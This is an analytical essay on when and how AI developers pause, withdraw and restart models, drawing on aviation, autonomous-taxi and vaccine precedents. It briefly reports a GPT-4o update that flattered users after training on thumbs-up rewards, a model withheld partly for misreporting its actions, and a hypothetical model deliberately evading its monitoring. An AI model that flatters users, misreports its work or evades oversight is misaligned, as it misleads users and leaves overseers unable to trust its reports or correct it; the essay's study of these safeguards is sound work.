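Amodei described Anthropic's measures as voluntary and unilateral, and no published rule appears to have required them. The safety policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 no longer committed it to pausing on its own. Meeting the threshold for AI-accelerated progress was significant under that policy, but Anthropic has not said that this required it to delay pretraining, hold back releases or introduce a waiting period.

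Amodei's proposals for legislation also suggest that Anthropic's measures were not yet obligations. He wants the law to block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. He presented Anthropic's measures as first steps towards following such a framework voluntarily, and said the company hoped to formalise them over time.

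OpenAI's August pause was different in this respect. Under a rule from April 2025, a Critical finding had to affect development, although the company could decide how much. Anthropic acted without such a rule, which suggests that its leaders took the risk seriously. But they can end a voluntary delay as freely as they began it. In August Anthropic had seen no need for a pause, and METR later judged that the company's risk report from that month understated how much its progress had accelerated. If Anthropic reads the evidence differently in January, it could likewise decide to go ahead.

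Anthropic has let outsiders see more of that decision than OpenAI did in September. Johnson reported that evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now work inside the company with "employee-like access". They may be able to see whether weight security and the alignment work have improved. Amodei said the delay would last longer if "we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", so Anthropic will still make that judgement itself.

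Anthropic could make its promise easier to check by publishing the restart condition before January. For example, it could require that an outside team fail to steal a dummy set of weights within a fixed time, and that the evaluators confirm specific improvements in alignment. Security tests like this are much easier to define than a test of whether a future model will be aligned, because Anthropic has not yet trained that model. It would therefore also need to schedule pauses during pretraining to reassess.

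## Withdrawing a system already in use and bringing it back

When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, no customer had built anything on it. Withdrawing a released model is harder because people already depend on it, the developer may be bound by contract to provide it, and outsiders have copies if the developer has published the weights.

Users usually come to depend on a system more over time, so a developer that waits months to withdraw it will probably cause more disruption than one that acts in the first week. People also get attached to particular models. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, for reasons unrelated to risk, so many users objected that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days.

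Contracts add pressure to restore a withdrawn model quickly. A developer may have promised a business customer that the service will work 99.9% of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. O'Brien and colleagues recommend including emergency exceptions in such contracts, because otherwise the developer may feel pressed to bring back a dangerous model. They also want developers to work out before release how much they would owe in refunds if they withdrew a model.

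### Published weights

In early 2023, about a week after Meta announced its LLaMA model and began sharing it with approved researchers, someone posted the weights publicly. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating.

Cloud companies can still stop offering the model, which many people use through them because large models need expensive hardware. The developer can also publish a repaired version. But anyone who wants to misuse the model can keep the old version and run it privately, where the developer can't monitor it. If such people account for 90% of the expected harm, a withdrawal that everyone else obeys averts at most 10% of it.

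O'Brien and colleagues left open models out of their framework because they consider restrictions on them "largely unenforceable". The problem is milder when a partner company holds the weights. For that case, O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to keep track of who has full access and where the model is running. The developer also needs a contractual right to make the partner stop using the model.

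### The order of work

A withdrawal should follow roughly the order below, although in an emergency the steps overlap.

The developer first looks for the smallest part it can switch off to remove the danger, such as one tool, one version or one user group's access. If nobody knows the cause yet, it is safer to stop more than may be necessary and then restore the parts that turn out to be safe.

Users then need a fallback, which could be an older version, ordinary software or people who do the work by hand. O'Brien and colleagues want developers and safety-critical customers to agree on one in advance. Even an agreed fallback may be too small. If AI answers 9,000 of a helpline's 10,000 daily calls and the remaining staff can handle only 1,000, nine callers in ten will get no answer on the day of the withdrawal. In some fields it may be better to limit the role of AI from the start, and O'Brien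 and colleagues give the decision to launch a nuclear weapon as an example.

The customers most at risk should hear about the withdrawal before other customers do. O'Brien and colleagues would start with safety-critical customers, such as makers of mental health apps, then contact other businesses and individual subscribers. Government agencies and rival developers may need to know even sooner if other models could have the same flaw. A detailed public announcement can help attackers, so it may have to wait until the flaw is fixed.

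A rollback can destroy evidence, so before switching versions, the developer should save the exact model, its instructions and the records of what it did. Engineers can then study the faulty version in isolation. If the danger is immediate, stopping it matters more than keeping complete records.

The developer should also announce the restart condition as early as possible, as Italy's privacy regulator did within two weeks of banning ChatGPT in 2023. Early on, nobody knows how hard the repair will be, so the developer is less tempted to set the condition to match whatever its engineers have achieved.

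### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's automated tests had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company released the update because users had responded well, and that this was "the wrong call".

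The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured whether users liked the answers, and the update's training had included a new reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. A model that had learned to please people would do well in both. The testers' unease was valuable because it didn't depend on users' approval, but OpenAI gave it too little weight.

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. About five days passed between the first release and the end of the rollback.

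OpenAI could act this quickly because it had an unusually good fallback. The previous version had served the same users until a few days earlier, and hardly anyone had come to depend on the new one yet.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trials look good. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial for some updates and said it would announce even subtle changes. Sixteen months later it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model misreported its actions, the kind of fault the new rule covers.

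### California's suspension of Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later explained that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which the taxi was supposed to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

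The next day, Cruise staff met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video shown at the meeting ended when the taxi first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned what happened next. The DMV found out from another agency, received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The taxis kept running for the 21 days between the meeting and the suspension, and for the first ten of those days the DMV did not have the full video.

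A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that staff had played or tried to play the full video for officials, but that poor internet connections had probably interfered in three meetings. It had so far found no proof that they meant to mislead anyone. The firm was still reviewing documents and couldn't interview a few people, partly because Cruise had laid off much of its staff (Stanford CIS, 2024). In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving the federal road safety agency a false record to influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). That admission concerned a written report that left out the dragging, so it doesn't settle what Cruise intended at the DMV meeting.

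The suspension was fairly narrow. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, and California's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) specifies "no set time" for the suspension to end. To get its permits back, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies behind the suspension. One was in the software, which Cruise updated through a recall in November. The other was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, and correcting that is much harder to prove. Cruise paused all its driving nationwide, even with people at the wheel, and replaced its chief executive and much of its leadership.

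Cruise's driverless taxi service never reopened. In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding the service because of the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition, and that it expected to save more than $1 billion a year (GM, 2024). Cruise's federal penalties were much smaller, at $500,000 for the false report and $1.5 million for incomplete reporting (the latter figure is from Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, 2024). GM's shares rose about 3% after the announcement (Michigan Public, 2024). The suspension may well have helped rivals get ahead, but GM might have abandoned such an expensive business anyway.

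Cruise could fix its software fault within weeks, but because it withheld information, the issue became whether regulators could believe the company. An AI developer that reports an incident incompletely takes the same risk, since a regulator that distrusts its reports has little reason to accept its evidence that the problem is fixed.

### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that pushes the aircraft's nose down automatically. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. Within days, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to remind pilots how to respond, but it let the aircraft keep flying.

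In early December, FAA staff estimated that without a fix to MCAS, a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its life, killing over 2,900 people, according to the 2020 *Final Committee Report* by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic majority. The estimate already allowed for the reminder to pilots and assumed that only one pilot in 100 would respond incorrectly.

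Most of the predicted crashes lay decades ahead, and the FAA expected a repair by July 2019. Spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years, 15 crashes amount to one per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft flying for the seven months until July would accumulate roughly 230 aircraft-years, giving a 2.4% chance of another crash in that time. Good Morning America gave the fleet's life as about 45 years, which would lower the chance to 1.6%. On these figures, waiting a few months could seem reasonable.

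The weak point was the assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail to recover from the fault. The day before the crash, a different Lion Air crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft and recovered with the help of an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. One of the two crews known to have faced it had therefore lost the aircraft. If half of crews failed, the expected number of crashes before July would rise from about 0.02 to about one. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared this with the FAA.

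Several other things kept the fleet in the air. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, told the committee's staff that the design relied on pilots to intervene and that changes to MCAS could wait. In February 2019 he had described the crash as a "one-off". A Boeing official told American Airlines pilots in November 2018 that a fix might take "six weeks-ish". Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft in the five months after the crash, exposing more people before the fix was ready.

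Nobody had decided beforehand how high the estimated risk had to be to ground the fleet. FAA staff presented their estimate to a review board in Seattle, but Bahrami said he didn't know its details, and the committee could not establish which senior officials had seen it. The estimate had little effect because there was no threshold and nobody was obliged to act on one.

On 10 March 2019, a 737 MAX flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. By 12 March, regulators in China, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the aircraft. That evening the FAA still saw "no basis to order grounding". It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after Boeing showed that the two flights had followed similar paths and that a part found in the wreckage was in a position that allows MCAS to activate.

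The other regulators had acted on suspicion, while the FAA waited for evidence of a common cause. The US transport department's inspector general later found that the FAA had wanted more detailed data and had not overruled its own staff, according to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*. No third aircraft crashed during those three days. But requiring that evidence before grounding the aircraft was a poor rule when two new aircraft of the same type had crashed within five months. HSToday reports that the inspector general recommended that the FAA document how it decides on urgent groundings.

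### Twenty months to return

The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, after a 20-month review. Boeing had to change the flight software so that MCAS no longer relied on a single sensor. It also had to reroute wires that did not meet the FAA's safety standards. Before each aircraft could return to service, its airline had to test the sensors and make a trial flight without passengers, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*.

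After lifting the grounding order, the FAA still had to approve each US airline's new pilot training before the airline could return the aircraft to service, according to AIN's *FAA Lifts Grounding Order for Boeing 737 Max* (2020). Boeing had originally designed and marketed the aircraft so that pilots of the older 737 wouldn't need simulator training, but in January 2020 it recommended such training for all of them.

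The long review was also useful for finding problems beyond the original fault. By autumn 2020, several new ones had emerged that seemed unrelated to the crashes, according to the House Transportation Committee. The FAA worked with foreign regulators throughout, and its head, Steve Dickson, took the new training and flew the aircraft himself, Aerospace Manufacturing and Design reported. Other countries still made their own decisions, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the aircraft until January 2023.

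### The short grounding of the 737 MAX 9

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off a nearly new 737 MAX 9 during an Alaska Airlines flight. Nobody died. The next day, the FAA grounded only aircraft with the same kind of panel, 171 in total. After collecting results from inspections of 40 of them, it approved an inspection and maintenance procedure on 24 January. Alaska's first aircraft returned to service two days later, 20 days after the grounding began.

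This stop could be short and narrow because mechanics could see whether a panel was secure. US accident investigators did not report until February that four bolts had been missing from the panel, but airlines could check their other aircraft without knowing how the factory had made the mistake. The MCAS fault was part of the design of every 737 MAX, so no inspection could separate safe aircraft from dangerous ones.

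Most faults in AI models resemble the MCAS fault, since every copy of a model has the same weights. A fault in one customer's settings, or in a tool connected to the model, is more like the loose panel. A developer that can show a fault is of this second kind can quickly restore service to unaffected customers.

### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause

On 13 April 2021, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended pausing Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine. Six women aged 18 to 48 had developed rare blood clots in the brain together with low levels of platelets, the cells that help blood clot, and one of them had died. Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses by then, which meant about 0.9 known cases per million doses.

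The pause gave the agencies time to look for more cases and to warn doctors that heparin, a common treatment for clots, could make these clots worse. The pause caused fairly little disruption because other vaccines made up more than 95% of the doses given in the United States. The CDC's outside advisers met the next day but put off a decision because they lacked data.

By 23 April, the agencies had confirmed 15 clotting cases, three of them fatal, among about 8 million doses. The known rate had doubled to 1.9 per million doses, and for women under 50 it was about seven per million. The CDC estimated that a million doses given to women aged 18 to 49 would prevent 297 hospital admissions and six deaths from Covid-19, compared with seven expected clotting cases. For older women, it estimated 394 prevented deaths and one clotting case. The advisers voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination for all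 adults, and the agencies lifted the ten-day pause that day, with a warning about the clots.

Some of the dissenters wanted a stronger warning for younger women, and they had a good point. The CDC's estimate of the benefit compared the vaccine with no vaccine, but many of these women could have chosen a different one. The agencies later moved toward the dissenters' position. By March 2022 they had confirmed 60 cases and nine deaths, and in May the FDA restricted the vaccine mainly to people who could not or would not take another.

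### Whether the pause damaged public confidence

Surveys found that confidence in this vaccine fell. In YouGov's polling, the share of Americans who considered it safe fell from 52% before the pause to 37% just after it. KFF, a health research organisation, found later in April that 46% of adults were confident in its safety, compared with 69% for the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. About one in five unvaccinated people told KFF that the news had changed their mind about getting a Covid-19 vaccine.

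Yet KFF found no fall in overall willingness. The share of adults who had been vaccinated or wanted a vaccine as soon as possible was 61% in March and 64% in April, while the share who would definitely refuse stayed at 13%. In an Ipsos poll, nearly nine in ten of those who had heard of the pause thought the agencies had acted responsibly. Denmark went further and dropped both the AstraZeneca and the Johnson & Johnson vaccines from its national programme, but by September 2021 it had fully vaccinated more than 80% of people aged 12 and over.

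These findings are compatible, because people can distrust one product while still trusting vaccines in general. It is harder to tell whether the pause slowed vaccination. The number of doses given per day in the United States peaked in mid-April and then fell, but many of the most eager people had already been vaccinated. The surveys also can't show how many people would have lost confidence if the agencies had known about the clots and carried on. An AI company that withdraws a model should probably expect customers to lose confidence in that model, and it will fare better if they have a good alternative.

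### What a restart condition should contain

O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for re-releasing a model that has proved capable of causing a catastrophe. A useful condition for re-release covers whether the developer has found the cause, tested the repair, had it checked independently, and arranged closer monitoring after the restart.

Returning a system to use without finding the cause of a failure can be deadly. In 1985 the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave a patient in Ontario a massive overdose. Its manufacturer could not reproduce the fault but suspected a switch, so it modified the mechanism and claimed to have made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Four more patients received massive overdoses over the next year and a half. Investigators traced accidents to software errors.

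The other restarts show that a full explanation is not always necessary.

| Restart | Was the cause known? | Evidence for restarting | Independent check | Watch afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX, 2020 | Yes | Redesigned software, and a sensor test and trial flight for each aircraft | The FAA, with foreign regulators | The FAA certified each newly built aircraft itself |
| 737 MAX 9, 2024 | Only in part | An inspection of every grounded aircraft | The FAA approved the inspection method | More FAA oversight of Boeing's factories |
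| Johnson & Johnson vaccine, 2021 | No, only a suspected immune reaction | Estimated benefits larger than the risk, plus a warning | A vote by outside advisers | Continued case reports, which led to restrictions |

When the cause is unknown, the decision-maker needs another way to limit the risk. Regulators could inspect each MAX 9, and the agencies could count the vaccine's cases and compare them with the deaths it prevented. Neither method would work for an AI model that had deliberately evaded its monitoring. Inspecting individual copies wouldn't help because they would all share the fault, and the count of incidents would be unreliable.

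A test of the repair should recreate the original failure and look for new ones. Whoever checks the repair should not depend on the company for income or for all the evidence. Cruise paid for both the legal and the technical review of its crash, so the DMV still had to judge for itself. Using several independent authorities can lengthen a stop. After a participant in AstraZeneca's vaccine trial fell ill in September 2020, the trial resumed in Britain within a week but not in the United States until late October.

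Finally, a gradual return can reveal faults that the tests missed. If a fault does not appear in n independent uses, its true rate is probably below 3/n, at 95% confidence. For example, if a developer first restores a model to 1% of its 500 million users and none of those 5 million people encounters the fault, it probably affects fewer than one user in 1.7 million. But this works only if the developer would notice the fault, which it may not if users like the faulty model, as OpenAI's trial users liked the sycophantic model in April 2025.

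### Restarting by the calendar, and never restarting

Fixing a withdrawn system often takes longer than anyone expects, so a fixed end date is risky, even though it helps customers and investors plan. Boeing's fix was supposed to take "six weeks-ish" but took almost two years. In December 2019, when Boeing still hoped for approval within weeks, Dickson told the company that its schedule was unrealistic. If the grounding had expired on a set date, the aircraft might have returned with the faulty software, or before anyone had dealt with the wiring.

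A stop can also last too long, because an official who approves a restart takes the blame if something goes wrong, while the people harmed by a needless delay are harder to identify. In July 1999, US health officials suspended RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, after reports of a bowel blockage in infants. Later estimates put the risk at roughly one in 10,000. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October, and it never returned. That was defensible in the United States, where rotavirus killed few children. Worldwide, the virus killed around half a million a year, mostly in poor countries, where the vaccine's benefit would have far exceeded its risk. The next rotavirus vaccine did not reach the US market until 2006.

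An authority can guard against both failures by setting a date for a decision and leaving the outcome open. The CDC's advisers did this in effect when they met on 14 April, found they had too little data and met again nine days later. For an AI model, the company or regulator could publish a review every two weeks, listing which parts of the restart condition the developer has met and what evidence is missing. The stop would continue until the developer had met every part, or until the reviewers concluded that it never could and withdrew the model permanently.

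## How a stop can cause harm, and how much time it buys

RotaShield's withdrawal spared some American infants a bowel blockage, but children in poor countries lost a vaccine that could have saved many of their lives. The alarm was genuine, but a stop can still do harm because the stopped system was usually doing something useful, which people then have to replace or go without. When an AI system is stopped, developers may also save up changes, research may continue elsewhere, and people may remember the alarm if it came to nothing. A stop does give the developer time to repair faults and prepare, though often much less time than the stop itself lasts.

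### When users turn to something else

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban later that month. Because the ban was sudden and covered only one country, economists could compare programmers who lost access with similar ones who kept it. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) did this in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, using more than 8,000 Italian, Austrian and French users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They subtracted the change in Austrian and French output after the ban from the change in Italian output, which removes the effects of anything common to all three countries, such as the approach of Easter.

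The main measure was whether a programmer published a release, a finished version of software that others can install. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of a release fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Broader measures of their activity showed no clear change, and neither did the output of programmers who listed no organisation.

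Italians quickly looked for ways around the ban. On the first working day, Google's index of searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a scale of 100. Over the week, it rose by an average of 21 points. The number of people using hard-to-block connections to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9%. These figures cover all Italian internet users, so they can't show how many people got back to ChatGPT.

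A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced this analysis with a larger one that covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and used different measures of output. The ban had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian programmers' work, except that they were about a third less likely to close an issue (a reported bug or request) on a given day. Programmers with newer accounts produced slightly more during the ban, and project owners accepted a larger share of their changes. ChatGPT may have been giving beginners faulty code that they couldn't recognise as faulty, or just distracting them.

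The 50% fall in the first version is therefore a poor guide to the harm caused by withdrawing a model. But the later result doesn't show that a withdrawal today would be harmless. ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, and Italian programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. A company that has handed whole projects to AI agents would lose much more.

Good alternatives make a stop less costly, but they can also make it less effective. If a developer withdraws a model worldwide, users can't get it back by pretending to be in France, but they can switch to a different one. Suppose a share s of the dangerous use moves to another system, where each use does r times as much harm. Then the share of harm averted is

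a = 1 − s × r.

If 80% of the dangerous use moves to a system that is half as dangerous, the stop averts 60% of the harm. If 90% moves to a system that is 20% more dangerous, the stop increases the harm by 8%. The outcome depends on how many dangerous users switch. A student who used the model for homework may give up, while a criminal who was earning money with it has a strong reason to find a replacement.

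The replacement for a halted technology can also cause deaths, as it did in Japan after the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011. The country's nuclear power stations shut down, and utilities burned fossil fuels instead. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) found that electricity prices rose, people used less energy, and more people died in very cold weather.

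A brief on an earlier version of this research, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, compared these deaths with those from the accident. The evacuation caused an estimated 1,232 deaths, and radiation was projected to eventually cause 130. If the results hold for the whole country, higher electricity prices probably killed more people than that within four years. Neidell and colleagues concluded that ending nuclear production contributed to more deaths than the accident itself.

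That comparison doesn't settle whether Japan was wrong to stop its reactors. Japan stopped them to prevent another accident, and the death toll of the first one doesn't show how likely or deadly a second would have been. If the shutdown killed more people than Fukushima did, preventing an accident of the same size could not justify it on deaths alone, even if that accident had been certain. Preventing a much deadlier accident near a large city might justify it. The evacuation deaths are also hard to classify, because the evacuation was itself a precaution.

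The deaths also depended on how Japan carried out the stop. People died because heating became more expensive, and the government could have offset the higher prices with subsidies for vulnerable households. A developer that withdraws an AI model can likewise reduce the harm by paying for the customers who would suffer most to use a replacement service.

### Saving up changes

Google's engineers also freeze releases, using a numerical trigger that the people involved agree on beforehand. Each service has a reliability target, and Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* defines the error budget as one minus that target. A service with a 99.9% target that receives a million requests in four weeks is allowed to fail on 1,000 of them. Measured in time, the budget is 43 minutes a month, the same as under a 99.9% service contract.

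Developers can use the budget as they like, for instance by launching features quickly and accepting some failures. Once it runs out, they stop releasing new features and work on reliability until the service is back within its target, though they still release urgent repairs. The arrangement makes sense because changes cause roughly 70% of Google's outages.

Even so, Google Cloud (2018) described a freeze as a last resort. One problem is that developers keep writing software during a freeze. If they save up 20 changes, each with an independent 2% chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure when they release them all is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%.

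Releasing the same 20 changes one at a time would also give a 33% chance of at least one failure, but the failure would be easier to fix. If the service breaks just after a single change, engineers know where to look and can undo it. After a batch of 20, they may need five rounds of testing to find the faulty change, even if they halve the number of possible causes each time. If they roll back the whole batch in the meantime, users also lose the changes that worked.

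Small trials help to avoid freezes. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* (SRE is site reliability engineering, the discipline that error budgets come from) recommends phased rollouts and experiments on 1% of users. A change that completely breaks a service for an hour causes 60 minutes of downtime if it is released to everyone, which is more than the whole month's budget, but the equivalent of only 36 seconds if it is released to 1% of users. In *Using SLOs and Error Budgets to Optimize for Reliability*, Joe Whitaker, a programme manager at Google, argued that teams should freeze only what needs freezing and let other releases continue.

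AI developers face a similar problem if they freeze releases while training continues. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and a company releases a model every two months, each new model can handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as the last. After a six-month freeze, the next model could handle tasks more than three times as long. Customers' precautions would be further out of date, and a fault that might have appeared mildly in an intermediate model could first appear in a severe form.

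This comparison has limits because a new model isn't a bundle of separate changes that engineers can undo one by one. A release freeze is safer if the company uses the time to improve its safeguards at least as fast as its models. Google's developers have to work on reliability during a freeze, and an AI developer could likewise move researchers to the safeguards that triggered the stop.

A longer freeze also widens the gap between what a company's staff know and what everyone else knows. The held-back model may already be helping to build its successor, while the public judges AI by a model several months older. Westover (2026) warned in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that a rule against dangerous deployments would discourage companies from releasing models and from giving them tasks that might reveal bad behaviour, such as tests of hacking. People outside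 could then feel safer because they were seeing less.

A developer can reduce this problem by letting outside testers use the frozen model and publish what they find. It can also stop its own staff from using the model for research, so that a release freeze doesn't give them a growing private advantage.

### Progress that catches up after a pause

During a training pause, chip deliveries continue, researchers keep having ideas, and engineers may go on collecting data for the next run. If the company can use all of this as soon as training restarts, progress will be unusually fast for a while and may make up for some or all of the delay.

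This catch-up effect is strongest for long pauses. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examined a proposal by the AI Futures Project for an international agreement to slow AI development over many years. Companies could keep researching algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. Computing power and unused algorithms would pile up like dry tinder, and anyone who broke the agreement could then use all the forbidden algorithms almost at once.

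One estimate discussed in a thread on the forum LessWrong about *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* was that rapid AI progress would happen 25 times faster if the agreement broke down in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it broke down in 2040. A year of progress would then take about two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second. A commenter objected that some steps take a fixed amount of time. If an experiment takes a week, more computers can run more experiments at once but can't shorten the week. That is a good reason to doubt the 2040 figure, although progress several times faster than normal would still be dangerous.

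Such figures are of little use for judging a halt that lasts a few weeks. If a company's computing power doubles every year, it will have twice as much after a year-long pause but only 8% more after six weeks.

How long a pause delays a company depends mainly on how much useful work continues during it. Suppose a company stops training for 60 days, but its other work still produces 80% of the company's normal progress. The pause then sets the company back by only 12 days. If saved-up computing power and ideas make progress 10% faster after the restart, the company will make up those 12 days in another 120. If the pause had also stopped the other work, the setback would have been 60 days, and making it up at the same speed would have taken 600 days.

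The restart condition can limit catch-up too. A company might have to return to its earlier amount of training in stages, or repeat its safety tests after using each new method it developed during the pause. Without such limits, a pause could move progress from a period when models are fairly weak to one when they are more dangerous. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, called it a "blunder" to halt AI and resume in a worse position. He preferred adjusting the speed of development to how well society could cope.

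Some benefits of a pause last even after a company's models catch up to the capabilities they would otherwise have had. If engineers use 60 days to repair the company's containment, the repair remains after the catch-up, so the research environment is safer even though the company has gained no time.

### Lost defensive uses

A capability that makes an AI model dangerous can also make it useful for defence. Amodei argues that AI systems are likely to be "among our best tools for defending" against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. A stop that keeps a model from attackers can therefore leave defenders without it.

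Suppose a new model would let defenders repair 1,000 software flaws in a month, and attackers using other tools find 2% of the unrepaired flaws each month. Holding the model back for a month would let attackers find about 20 flaws that defenders could have repaired. But releasing it to everyone might be worse, because attackers could use the same model, and finding a flaw is usually quicker than getting every affected organisation to install a repair.

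Developers can avoid much of this dilemma by giving defenders access first, as OpenAI did with Astra's strongest cyber functions. This works less well if defenders are numerous and hard to identify. A small hospital needs protection as much as a bank does, but is less likely to be on a list of trusted testers.

A similar argument applies to when to pause training. Westover acknowledged that it might be better to continue until models are good enough to help AI companies secure their own systems, and pause then. The company would have more capable assistants during the pause, but relying on them is unwise if it paused because they might be deceptive.

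### Repeated false alarms

If a company keeps stopping its models and nothing turns out to be wrong, staff and customers may take the next stop less seriously. In the earlier comparison of triggers, the "cannot rule out" standard was right about 11% of the time. At that rate, there is a 56% chance that a company's first five stops will all be false alarms. The chance is 17% for the trigger that was right 30% of the time.

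Tornado warnings provide some of the best evidence on this effect, because about three-quarters of those in the United States have been false alarms and the rate varies from place to place. In a 2009 study of American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between places), a tornado killed between 12% and 29% more people than expected.

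In 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues cast doubt on the usual explanation. In four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, the actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether its residents would take shelter. People generally thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Surveys only record what people say they do, so these don't rule out the effect that Simmons and Sutter found. But they suggest that the public may tolerate more false alarms than officials fear.

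Unlike residents who receive a few tornado warnings a year, AI staff may see every alarm, know how many were false and lose days of work to each one. But outsiders often can't tell a false alarm from a successful stop. If a developer holds back a dangerous model and no disaster follows, the public sees the same result as if the model had been safe.

A developer can protect its credibility by publishing what it found after each stop, even if it found nothing. It should also be open about weak evidence, as US health agencies were when they paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine.

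### What a six-week delay gains

Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay may postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or 5–7% of the length of the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, got this median estimate from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, but thought it was slightly too low.

The gain is so small because pretraining is only one part of the work. Anthropic's researchers can keep looking for better algorithms, preparing data, running smaller experiments and improving the models they have. When the large run begins in January, it can use what they have learned in the meantime, so it should produce a better model than a run started in November. Delaying a run helps most when no other work can progress without its result.

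The estimate also excludes the work on alignment and security that Anthropic wanted the time for. Better security in January would be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the original date. But a delay of two or three days would do almost nothing to help the rest of society prepare.

### What a waiting period gains

Waiting periods gain more time because they slow AI's contribution to AI research every time a new model appears. Amodei proposed that US law require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. He compared the waiting period to "a control rod" in a nuclear reactor (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*).

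Lifland estimated how much this would delay the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Waiting period for every new model | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
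| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The first two columns of estimates are medians, and Lifland stressed that the longer wait was highly uncertain. The two sets of results agree fairly well, but they come from the same model. If that model is wrong about how strongly AI speeds up research, both sets will be wrong in the same direction.

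The 14-day figures assume that a company keeps the waiting period in place for as long as AI is taking over AI research, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. Lifland assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model, which he called generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid much of the delay by making many small improvements and calling each one minor.

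A company that has to wait 14 days before using its new model for research can still use the previous one. If the new model would make research 10% faster, the same work would have taken 12.7 days with it, so the company loses only 1.3 days. It loses 4.7 days if the new model would make research 50% faster, and 9.3 days if it would triple the speed.

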